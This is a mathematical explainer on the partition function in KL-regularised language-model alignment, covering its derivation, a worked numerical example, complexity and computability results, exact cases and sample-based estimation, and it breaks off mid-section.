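# The partition function in KL-regularised alignment: computing it, estimating it and doing without it

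## What the tilted distribution is and what its normalising constant measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. After initial training, developers usually want to shift those probabilities towards responses that earn a high reward, a number that comes from a model of human preferences or an automatic check such as a unit test. They also want the new model to stay close to the starting model, which already writes fluently and in varied ways. KL-regularised reinforcement learning combines these aims by maximising average reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting model.

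The exact solution to this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential function of the reward, then divides by the number that makes the results sum to one. That number is the partition function, Z(x), and it differs from prompt to prompt. The rest of the formula is easy to evaluate for any given response, but Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give, which is usually infeasible to compute for language models.

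*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two papers by Jaques and colleagues, from 2017 and 2019, as early uses of the objective on language models. The objective is now best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of texts.

### The objective

Write x for a prompt and y for a complete response. The reference policy π_ref(y|x) is the starting model. Its probability for a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a single pass through the network gives it. The reward r(x,y) is a number. The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

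KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping its arguments generally changes its value. The objective for one prompt is

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π, and the KL coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference policy.

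Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward response. Korbak and colleagues call this outcome "distribution collapse", and they argue that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the optimum of the unpenalised objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for the penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on.

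Values of β vary a lot. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, train on mathematics problems with 0.001 and 0.005. These numbers mean little without the scale of the reward, because the optimal policy depends on r and β only through their ratio r/β. Doubling all rewards therefore has the same effect on it as halving β. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) writes the same objective with an inverse temperature η = 1/β, so a larger η means a smaller β.

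### Deriving the tilted distribution

Start by putting the reward and the penalty under one average:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r = β log exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets does not sum to one over responses. Let Z(x) be its sum, and divide by it:

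Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the square bracket equals Z(x) π*(y|x). Substitute that, and pull log Z(x) out of the sum, which works because the probabilities π(y|x) add up to one:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. So π*, called the tilted distribution or Gibbs policy, is the unique optimum. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling flow-matching models, gives the derivation in this compact form, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result as a lemma that holds for every policy π.

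Fan (2026) derives the same optimum with calculus in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, adding a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one and setting the derivative to zero. The log-ratio log(π/π_ref) must then equal r/β plus a constant, and the constraint fixes the constant at −log Z. The algebra above also gives the value of the objective at every other policy, which the rest of this section uses.

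Fan's conditions for the derivation are β > 0, rewards with an upper bound (so that Z is finite), and a reference policy that gives positive probability to everything π can produce. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*, however large its reward. The maximisation runs over all distributions, so a particular neural network may not be able to represent π*.

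### What β log Z is worth

Put π = π* into the last formula for J. The KL term vanishes, and

β log Z(x) = max over π of J(π).

So β log Z is the highest score, after the KL penalty, that any policy can reach on this prompt. In reinforcement learning this is the optimal value function, which *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes as V* = β log Z.

Putting π = π_ref into the same formula gives something different. A policy that never moves pays no penalty, so J(π_ref) is just the reference policy's mean reward. Rearranged:

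β log Z(x) = E_{π_ref}[r(x,y)] + β KL(π_ref‖π*).

The optimal value of the regularised objective therefore exceeds the reference policy's mean reward by exactly β KL(π_ref‖π*). Zhang derives this identity by treating the unknown constant as a free intercept in a regression and solving for its best value.

The direction of the KL is easy to confuse here because β log Z has two correct formulas that use opposite directions. Averaging over the reference policy gives β log Z = E_{π_ref}[r] + β KL(π_ref‖π*). Writing out J(π*) from its definition gives β log Z = E_{π*}[r] − β KL(π*‖π_ref), where the average is over the tilted policy and the divergence is subtracted.

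There is also a reading at the level of single responses. Taking logs in the definition of π* gives

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x),

so a response gains probability under tilting only if its reward exceeds β log Z. The constant acts as a break-even reward for the prompt.

### Z depends only on the distribution of rewards

The sum that defines Z is an average over the reference policy:

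Z(x) = E_{π_ref}[exp(r(x,y)/β)].

The moment generating function of a random variable r is M(t) = E[exp(t r)]. So Z(x) is the moment generating function of the reward, for responses drawn from the reference policy, evaluated at t = 1/β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) builds a training method on this observation.

Z is a sum over an enormous set of texts, but it depends only on the distribution of their rewards under the reference policy. Two unrelated prompts have the same Z if their reward distributions are the same, and replacing one response with a hundred paraphrases that each have the same reward, and together have the same probability, leaves Z unchanged. This reduces the problem to a one-dimensional distribution, and mostly to its upper end, where the exponential is large.

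β log Z falls towards the reference policy's mean reward as β grows, and rises towards the highest reward among responses with positive reference probability as β shrinks to zero. According to Jia and colleagues, if the set of responses is finite, the policy in the second limit puts all its mass on the reward-maximising responses. If several tie, they keep their relative weights from the reference policy.

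The size of Z has no meaning on its own, because it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z by exp(c/β) and adds c to β log Z, but it leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. A large Z may therefore mean that tilting can raise the expected reward a lot, or only that the reward model's scores are high overall.

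### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The "weight" columns show π_ref exp(r/β), and each column sums to Z.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | Weight, β = 0.5 | π*, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.2 | π*, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.426 | 0.900 | 0.004 |
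| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.315 | 13.357 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.546 | 0.259 | 220.265 | 0.939 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2.111 | 1 | 234.522 | 1 |

Take β = 0.5. Then log Z ≈ 0.747 and β log Z ≈ 0.374.

We can check that this is the value of the best policy by computing J(π*) from its definition. The mean reward under π* is 0.315 × 1 + 0.259 × 2 ≈ 0.832. The divergence KL(π*‖π_ref) is about 0.917 nats, so the penalty is 0.5 × 0.917 ≈ 0.459. The difference is about 0.374, which matches the value above.

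The mean reward under π_ref is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, and KL(π_ref‖π*) is about 0.527 nats, so the reference-policy identity also gives 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.527 ≈ 0.374.

A policy that always answers C earns the top reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference policy is log 100 ≈ 4.605 nats, so its score is 2 − 2.303 ≈ −0.303. At this β, that is worse than the unchanged reference policy, which scores 0.11.

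At β = 0.2, Z rises to about 234.5, and C, which the reference policy produces once in a hundred attempts, gets about 94% of the probability. Always answering C now scores about 1.079, just short of the optimum of 1.092. The break-even reward rises from 0.374 at β = 0.5 to 1.092, which is above B's reward of 1. B's probability therefore falls from 0.09 under the reference policy to 0.057, whereas at β = 0.5 it rose to 0.315.

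Nearly all of Z at β = 0.2 comes from a response that a small sample from the reference policy would probably miss, and real settings can be far more extreme. Jia and colleagues consider β = 0.001 with rewards of 0 and 1, where tilting multiplies the odds of a correct response over an incorrect one by e^1000, or about 2 × 10^434. That number is too large for double-precision arithmetic, so code that uses Z at such settings has to work with log Z. Jia and colleagues also warn that the formula describes an idealised target. Practical algorithms normalise rewards and clip their updates, so they may not reach it. A small β is therefore weak evidence that a trained model is anywhere near as concentrated as its π*.

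### The name, and the Bayesian reading

The term "partition function" comes from statistical mechanics. A system at a fixed temperature occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units, and the partition function is the sum of these factors over all states. The symbol Z stands for the German *Zustandssumme*, "sum over states". In KL-regularised alignment, reward replaces negative energy and β replaces temperature, although physicists use β for inverse temperature.

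Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that the reward supplies about each response, and π* is the posterior. When no reward is above zero, this is literally Bayes' rule, because exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that a judge accepts the response. Z is then the share of reference responses the judge would accept. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing π*, and at β = 0.5 the acceptance rate is about 0.039. In general exp(r/β) can exceed 1, and Fan calls it a pseudo-likelihood. Training a policy on J then amounts to variational inference, the standard technique for fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior by minimising a KL divergence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to whole trajectories of an agent.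 Korbak and colleagues claim that the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of target distribution from the problem of approximating it or sampling from it. A model can fail because of either one, and the remedies differ. Korbak and colleagues concede that the view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

### Which tasks need Z

Some uses of the tilted distribution require the value of Z(x):

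- The absolute probability of a response. Computing π*(y|x) means dividing by Z(x). The weight of B at β = 0.5 is 0.665, and only the sum of 2.111 turns that into a probability of 0.315.
- The gap between a trained policy and the optimum. The gap is β log Z − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*). Samples from the trained policy are enough to estimate J(π), but a score of 0.30 in the example says nothing about the remaining headroom until β log Z ≈ 0.374 is available for comparison. The gap is then 0.074, or about 0.15 nats of divergence from π*.
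- A regression target for one response. Matrenok and colleagues fit β log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ is the model in training, to r − β log Z for each response separately. If the constant is simply left out, the targets in the example call for probabilities of 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which sum to 2.11, and no policy can meet them.

Other uses do not:

- Comparing two responses to the same prompt. In the ratio π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) the constant cancels and leaves the reference odds times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). For C against A at β = 0.5 that is (0.01/0.90) × e^4 ≈ 0.61, the same as 0.259/0.426. Rafailov and colleagues base their training method on this cancellation.
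- Comparing two policies on the same prompt. The difference between their scores J contains no Z, and the higher score belongs to the policy with the smaller KL(π‖π*).
- Improving a policy by gradient steps on J. Since β log Z does not depend on the policy's parameters, its gradient is zero.

The cancellation works only within a prompt. Fan shows that, for one fixed prompt, maximising the log-likelihood of reference samples with weights exp(r/β) minimises KL(π*‖π_θ), and that Z(x) can be dropped as a constant factor. But Z(x) varies across prompts, so dropping it from a loss that averages over many prompts multiplies each prompt's weight by its own Z(x). At β = 0.5, a prompt on which the reference policy always earns reward 2 has Z = e^4 ≈ 54.6, so it would count about 26 times as much as the three-response example, even though the reference policy is already optimal on it. This weighting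 changes the final model only if the model can't match π* on every prompt and has to trade prompts off against each other.

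## Deciding whether the constant can be computed exactly

Papers on KL-regularised alignment routinely call Z(x) intractable without distinguishing between three claims. The first is that the sum has too many terms to list. The second, about worst-case complexity, is that no efficient algorithm computes the sum correctly for every reward function. The third, about computability, is that for some reward functions no algorithm computes it correctly, however long it runs.

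Whether Z(x) can be computed exactly depends on the structure of the reward and the reference policy more than on the number of terms in the sum. For example, if every response earns the same reward c, then Z(x) = exp(c/β), whether there are three responses or 10^188. A few useful combinations of reward and reference policy also allow exact computation.

### The number of terms

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) multiplies a fixed language model's probability by exp(−E), where a second network computes the energy E from the whole text. This has the same form as the tilted distribution, with −E in place of r/β. The model reads 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes the next 40 from a vocabulary of 50,096. There are 50,096^40, or about 10^188, possible continuations, and computing the constant exactly would require running both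 networks on each one. At 10^18 continuations a second, this would take about 10^170 seconds.

Listing every term in the sum is feasible only for very short outputs. A one-token output has 50,096 terms, and a two-token output has about 2.5 billion. Deng and colleagues enumerate the options for the last token of each text, where no later tokens have to be considered, and use the exact result to check their sampled estimates.

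### Generating one token at a time does not help

An ordinary language model normalises over the vocabulary at each step, which takes little compute and avoids listing every possible response. Tilting each next-token distribution doesn't remove the difficulty of computing Z(x), because the right tilt for a token depends on everything that could follow it.

Write y_≤t for the first t tokens of a response and y_<t for the tokens before position t. The prefix value is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of a partial response:

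Z(x, y_≤t) = E_{π_ref}[ exp(r(x,y)/β) | y_≤t ].

Add up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with y_≤t. The total is π_ref(y_≤t|x) Z(x, y_≤t) / Z(x). Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the tilted next-token probability:

π*(y_t|x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) · Z(x, y_≤t) / Z(x, y_<t).

Deng and colleagues derive the same formula for their model. The value of each prefix is the partition function for the prompt extended by that prefix. The value of the empty prefix is Z(x), so the full constant is already in the denominator for the first token. The numerator for that token is a sum over the 39 remaining tokens, with about 10^183 terms. Multiplying the formula over all positions cancels every intermediate prefix value and leaves the required exp(r/β)/Z(x).

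In the three-response example from the previous section, suppose that B and C begin with the same token and A begins with another. At β = 0.5, the prefix value of the shared token is (0.665 + 0.546)/0.10 ≈ 12.11. Its reference probability is 0.10, so its tilted probability is 0.10 × 12.11/2.111 ≈ 0.574, which equals the sum of the tilted probabilities of B and C. We can't compute the factor 12.11/2.111 from the token alone.

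A correct sampler needs to know the fraction of a prefix's completions that succeed, which is the prefix value, and not only whether any can succeed. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a uniform reference over strings of D bits and a constraint that at least one bit is 0. Its sampler draws one bit at a time and redraws whenever a perfect checker reports that no valid completion remains. For D = 3 there are seven valid strings, and each should have probability 1/7. The sampler produces only valid strings, but it produces 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/8, because it redraws only at the last bit, after the prefix 11.

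### Hidden satisfiability problems

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. The standard hard problem is satisfiability: given a logical formula over n true-or-false variables, decide whether any assignment makes it true. Checking one assignment is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether a satisfying one exists. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for satisfiability, and #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for counting the satisfying assignments.

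A tilted distribution can encode satisfiability with almost no machinery. Let the reference policy write n bits by fair coin flips, and let the reward be 1 if the bits satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. If s of the 2^n assignments satisfy it, then

Z = [(2^n − s) + s e^{1/β}] / 2^n = 1 + (e^{1/β} − 1) · s/2^n.

Anyone who knows Z exactly can solve for s at any β. Computing Z exactly is therefore #P-hard, even though the reference policy is trivial and the reward of any single response is easy to check.

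Even a rough estimate of Z is hard to compute when β is small. If β is set so that e^{1/β} = 2^{n+1}, then Z = 1 when the formula has no solution and Z = 3 − 2^{−n}, which is at least 2.5, when it has exactly one. With more solutions, Z is larger still. An estimate that is always within a factor of 1.5 of Z would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

The β this requires is 1/((n+1) log 2), about 0.014 for 100 variables, which is well inside the range people use. At β = 0.001, one of the settings in Jia and colleagues' mathematics runs, the argument covers formulas with up to 1,441 variables. At β = 1, Z lies between 1 and e for every formula, so a guess of 1.65 is always within a factor of about 1.65. Rough approximation is therefore hard only when β is small, although exact computation is hard at every β.

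Exact computation can also be intractable in more structured settings, even when the reference policy is easy to sample from. *Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (Vembu, Gärtner and Boley, 2009) considers cycles through some or all of N points, which are easy to sample uniformly. In this report's notation, let the reward be the number of edges that a cycle shares with a given graph, and set 1/β = log(N!·N), so that β is about 0.057 for ten points. If the graph contains a cycle through all N points, that cycle contributes (N!·N)^N to the unnormalised sum. If it contains none, each cycle contributes at most (N!·N)^(N−1), and since there are fewer than N!·N cycles, the sum is below (N!·N)^N. Computing the sum therefore decides whether the graph contains a cycle through all N points, which is an NP-hard problem.

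Vembu and colleagues also show that uniform sampling is enough to approximate Z efficiently if the gap Δ between the highest and lowest reward is a bounded multiple of β. They bound the number of steps needed to draw one exact sample from the tilted distribution by exp(Δ/β), so the guarantee becomes useless in the regime where the satisfiability argument applies.

In the examples so far, the reward makes the constant hard to compute. The reference policy can also make it hard. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, build a model that writes m random bits and then checks them against a formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops; otherwise it writes one more symbol before stopping. The constraint is only that the text must be exactly m + 1 symbols long, counting the end marker. Yet the probability of meeting it is the number of satisfying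 assignments divided by 2^m, so computing that probability is #P-hard.

Botta and colleagues give a version that needs no unproved assumption about efficient algorithms. Their model generates D − 1 random bits and then a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. For some choice of the secret prefix, an algorithm that can only query the model needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average to produce a string that has an even number of ones and that the model could generate.

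### Approximate counting and approximate sampling

In the worst case, drawing from π* without computing Z(x) does not avoid these difficulties. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that, for a broad class of problems, an efficient algorithm for approximate counting gives an efficient algorithm for approximate sampling, and the reverse. In KL-regularised alignment, "counting" means estimating partition functions.

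The next-token formula lets us go from counting to sampling. Someone who can evaluate prefix values can use it to compute each next-token probability and draw the response from left to right.

From sampling to counting, start from the definition of π* and rearrange it, for any response y with positive probability:

Z(x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π*(y|x).

Everything on the right is easy to compute except π*(y|x), which we can estimate from samples. We draw many responses from π* and record how often the most common first token appears. We then fix that token, draw many continuations from π* given that token, and record how often the most common second token appears, repeating this until the response ends. The product of the recorded frequencies estimates π*(y|x) for the response y made up of the chosen tokens. For a 40-token response, if each frequency is within 0.25% of its true value,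 the estimate of Z is within about 10%. The three-response example needs only one step. If C makes up 25.9% of the samples at β = 0.5, then Z ≈ 0.546/0.259 ≈ 2.11.

The procedure needs a sampler that can continue from any prefix, and not every sampler can. The technical condition is self-reducibility, meaning that fixing part of the answer leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example where this condition fails. A sampler can easily generate random documents that state a number and then its two prime factors, by picking two primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. But continuing from a given product requires factoring it, and there is no known efficient algorithm for that. So a sampler that can generate whole responses doesn't necessarily provide next-token probabilities.

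The formula example is self-reducible because fixing some bits leaves a smaller formula. Therefore, under standard complexity assumptions, any general-purpose sampler for tilted distributions must be slow or inaccurate on some inputs, whether or not it computes Z explicitly.

Training the model for longer does not remove the obstacle, because even a fully converged run may miss π* if the architecture can't express it. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, point out that a standard language model does only a polynomial amount of computation per token, so it cannot represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities take more computation than that. No amount of data or training compute changes this unless the parameter count grows faster than any polynomial in the text length. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*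 (2024) proves a related result for conditioning on a yes-or-no check. If P ≠ NP (that is, if satisfiability has no efficient algorithm), there is an efficient language model and an efficient check such that no efficient language model can produce exactly the responses that pass, let alone with the right probabilities.

### When no algorithm exists

If there are finitely many possible responses, an algorithm can compute the partition function by adding up the terms. The function can be uncomputable only if there are infinitely many. Lin and McCarthy (2022), in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, derive uncomputability from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for all programs.

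Every binary string x of length |x| gets a base weight of 1/3^(|x|+1). These weights sum to one because they are the probabilities of a simple language model that, at each step, writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3. If a program that needs no input halts, exactly one string is a complete record of its run, and that string gets an extra weight k. So Z is 1 + k if the program halts and 1 if it doesn't. Each individual weight is easy to compute, because checking whether a string is a valid record is quick, but anyone who knew Z would know whether the program halts.

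Because k can be arbitrarily large, approximation fails too. Lin and McCarthy prove that no single randomised algorithm can estimate Z to within a fixed factor, with success probability above 2/3, for all weight functions of this kind. They show that an idealised transformer with unlimited numerical precision can implement these weights.

The construction does not carry over to ordinary alignment because the reward it requires has no known upper limit. To give a record of length |x| the extra weight k, the reward r must satisfy exp(r/β) = 1 + k·3^(|x|+1), so it grows by about 1.1β for each additional bit of the record. If the program halts, the reward is finite, but nobody can bound it in advance without knowing how long the program might run.

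The partition function Z can be computed to any desired accuracy under either of two common conditions. The first is a limit on the number of tokens, which makes the sum finite. The second is a known maximum reward r_max, provided the reference policy eventually stops with probability one. One can then sum over responses, shortest first, until those left have total reference probability at most ε. They can add at most ε·exp(r_max/β) to Z, so a small enough ε gives the desired accuracy. This follows from a theorem of Lin and McCarthy about weights that never exceed the probabilities of a normalised model. The theorem applies because subtracting r_max from every reward makes the tilted model's weights no larger than the reference probabilities.

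Even when the constant is computable, computing it can be impractical. In the three-response example, suppose someone has listed A and B, which together cover 99% of the reference probability, and knows that no reward exceeds 2. Z must then lie between 1.565 and 2.111 at β = 0.5, but between 14.3 and 234.5 at β = 0.2. Lin and McCarthy also note that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time estimator is accurate for every expressive model, even with a length limit.

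### Cases with an exact answer

The table lists the main cases where the constant can be computed exactly. Here v is the vocabulary size, T is the response length, and p is the pass rate. When rewards are 0 or 1, the pass rate is the probability that a sampled response earns reward 1.

| Reward | Reference policy | How to get Z(x) | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the first k tokens | Any | Sum over the possible openings | v^k terms |
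| Adds over tokens | Tokens independent of each other | Product of one small sum per position | T·v terms |
| Adds over tokens, or depends on a finite-state check | Finite-state, such as an n-gram or hidden Markov model | Backward recursion over states | About T × number of states × v |
| 0 or 1, with known pass rate p | Any | 1 − p + p·e^{1/β} | One line |

The first row includes the requirement that a response begin with given words. Pachet and Roy single this out as the easy case, because the model can start from those words. If the reward depends only on the first token, as when a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, one pass through the model gives every probability needed to compute Z.

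For rewards that add over tokens, let p_t(a) be the probability of token a at position t and r_t(a) its reward there. If the tokens are independent, the exponential of the sum splits into a product and

Z(x) = Π_t Σ_a p_t(a) exp(r_t(a)/β).

For the sizes in Deng and colleagues' experiment, this would cut the work from 10^188 terms to about two million. But it requires tokens to be independent, and in real language models they are not. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love". This takes one lookup if tokens are independent, but an autoregressive model requires a sum over every text with that ending. A reward for the last token alone is trivially additive, so additivity doesn't help without a simple reference policy.

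A finite-state check reads the response from left to right and tracks only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Examples include checking whether brackets balance up to some fixed depth and whether the text has exactly twelve syllables. The reference policy must also be finite-state. An n-gram model qualifies because its next token depends only on the last few. The recursion starts at the final position, where each joint state of the check and the model has the value exp(r/β), and works backwards, setting each state's value to the average of its successors' values. This is the prefix-value calculation, except that all prefixes leading to the same state share one value. With a model that looks back one token, a vocabulary of 50,096, a response of 40 tokens and a check with m states, this takes about 10^11 × m multiplications, which is feasible for small m.

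A transformer's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, so in general no two prefixes share a state and the recursion saves no computation. Pachet and Roy use this point to argue that, contrary to common belief, a regular constraint (one that a finite-state check can enforce) is not enough to make exact conditioning tractable. Their fixed-length constraint is regular, but exact conditioning on it is still #P-hard.

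The number of states also matters. Botta and colleagues show that finding a string of bits whose weighted sum hits an exact target is NP-hard even when the reference policy is uniform. If the weights are small whole numbers, the running total can take only a modest number of values, so the recursion has few states and is fast. The problem is hard only when the weights are so large that there are too many possible totals to track.

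The pass-rate formula works for any reference policy and any check, because Z depends only on the distribution of rewards. With p = 0.25 and β = 0.5 it gives 0.75 + 0.25 × e² ≈ 2.597. However, p itself can be hard to compute. In the satisfiability example p is s/2^n, and s is hard to count. The formula gives an exact value only where p is known by construction, for instance when the reference policy picks uniformly among options and the designer knows how many are right. In practice people estimate p from samples. A related approach is to transform the reward so that its distribution is known in advance, as quantile rewards do.

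### Recent results on tilted language models

Two recent papers study this problem for language models directly, and both measure cost in queries rather than running time.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, ask how many prefix-value queries it takes to draw one response of n tokens from the tilted distribution. With exact prefix values, the number is linear in n. Real systems have at best approximate values, usually from a trained network. If each value may be off by a constant factor, errors in the next-token probabilities can compound along the response. Older algorithms correct for this by backtracking when a prefix turns out badly, and they use about n² queries. Golowich and colleagues prove that this is essentially optimal, because no algorithm can come close to the target distribution in every case with far fewer than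 n²/log² n queries. Their result settled a question that Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010. For a response of 1,000 tokens, approximation error raises the number of queries from about a thousand to roughly a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The bound falls if the sampler knows in advance that the target belongs to a restricted class F of distributions. For a fixed vocabulary, about n·√(log|F|) queries then suffice, where |F| is the number of distributions in F. Golowich and colleagues offer this as a model of test-time training, in which a system updates its weights while working on a problem. The algorithm has to enumerate the class, so it may not save time.

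Sampling is manageable given reasonably accurate prefix values, because its quadratic complexity is still polynomial. The difficulty is in obtaining those values, which cannot be done efficiently in the worst case.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study algorithms that have no access to prefix values and can only sample complete responses and query their rewards. Their key quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. It is roughly the number of samples from π_ref needed to draw a response that π* favours. In the three-response example, which has a single prompt, the coefficient is 25.9 at β = 0.5 and 93.9 at β = 0.2, and response C has the largest ratio in both cases.

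Foster and colleagues prove that learning a near-optimal policy can require a number of samples on the order of the coverage coefficient or an exponential in 1/β, whichever is smaller. Their proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many, and assumes rewards with a range of one and a model with enough features. An algorithm can beat the bound only by checking the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class it is searching. They also give an algorithm that needs an amount of computation polynomial in the coverage coefficient. It estimates Z from reference samples and uses the estimate to accept or reject further samples. If an autoregressive model can represent π*, a version that explores token by token depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, and can need far less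 computation.

### What the worst case leaves open

For 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of p, the coverage coefficient on a single prompt is e^{1/β}/(1 − p + p·e^{1/β}), which approaches 1/p as β shrinks. At β = 0.001 and a pass rate of 10% it is 10, even though e^{1/β} is enormous. The pass rate is 2^{−n} in the satisfiability example with a single solution and 2^{−(D−1)} in the secret-prefix model of Botta and colleagues. Both constructions make approximation hard by rewarding only responses that the reference policy almost never writes. The exponential bounds are therefore no reason to avoid estimating Z for a task that the reference policy solves one time in ten.

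Hard instances can be scarce even among satisfiability problems. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) trains models on distributions built from random formulas, drawn near a critical ratio of clauses to variables so that they are reasonably hard. Language models provide a similar example. A string can usually be split into tokens in many ways, and its probability under a language model is the sum of the probabilities of all these tokenisations. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, but reports cases in which the standard tokenisation accounted for nearly all of the sum.

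No comparable result shows that Z is easy to compute for the reward models people use. A neural reward model has no known structure for a recursion to exploit, so the exact methods above don't apply, but this doesn't prove that Z is hard to approximate. Approximation is doubtful for prompts with very low pass rates, or with a continuous reward whose upper tail the reference policy rarely reaches. A few hundred samples for such a prompt may all have ordinary rewards whether or not a rare excellent response exists.

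## Estimating the constant from reference-model samples

Because Z(x) is an average over the reference policy's responses, anyone who can sample from that policy and compute rewards can estimate it from a random batch. The number of responses needed can be as low as eight or higher than 10^20.

### The estimator

For one prompt x, draw n responses independently from π_ref, compute their rewards r_1, …, r_n, and average the importance weights w_i = exp(r_i/β):

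Ẑ = (1/n) Σ_i exp(r_i/β).

The samples have to come from π_ref at temperature 1, without truncation such as top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens. Otherwise the average estimates the partition function for a different reference policy.

To avoid overflow at small β, subtract the highest reward in the batch, m, before exponentiating:

β log Ẑ = m + β log[ (1/n) Σ_i exp((r_i − m)/β) ].

No exponent is now above zero. The average in square brackets lies between 1/n and 1, which gives a useful check:

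m − β log n ≤ β log Ẑ ≤ m.

The estimate of β log Z cannot exceed the best reward in the batch, and at small β it nearly equals that reward. With eight responses and β = 0.001, the estimate is at most about 0.002 below it.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use this estimator on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards, drawing eight responses per prompt at β = 0.5. They do all the sampling before training starts. It needs no gradients and runs in parallel, so it takes fairly little time and compute.

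### The logarithm is biased low

Each weight has expected value Z, so Ẑ is unbiased at every batch size. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) shows this for normalising constants in general. But most uses need log Z, and log Ẑ is too low on average because the logarithm is concave (Jensen's inequality).

To find the size of the bias, write Ẑ = Z(1 + δ). The relative error δ has mean zero and variance Var(w)/(nZ²). Since log(1 + δ) ≈ δ − δ²/2,

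E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − Var(w)/(2nZ²).

The correction for β log Ẑ is β times the correction for log Ẑ. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) proves that this term is exact in the limit of large n if the weights have a finite moment of some order above two and the average of 1/Ẑ stays bounded as n grows. The second condition holds if rewards are bounded below.

In the three-response example, Var(w)/Z² is about 7.0 at β = 0.5, so with 100 draws log Ẑ is about 0.035 nats too low on average. At β = 0.2 the ratio is about 87, and the formula fails for small batches. With four draws it predicts a shortfall of 10.9 nats, but the shortfall can't exceed 5.46 nats, because log Z is 5.46 and log Ẑ can't go below zero when no reward is negative.

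Averaging log Ẑ over ten batches of 16 draws doesn't reduce the bias, because each batch's estimate still has the bias of a 16-draw estimate. Averaging all 160 weights before taking the logarithm is better.

### Two criteria for the number of samples

One way to choose n is to ask for a small root-mean-square error. The weight divided by Z is the ratio π*/π_ref, so the relative variance of a single weight is

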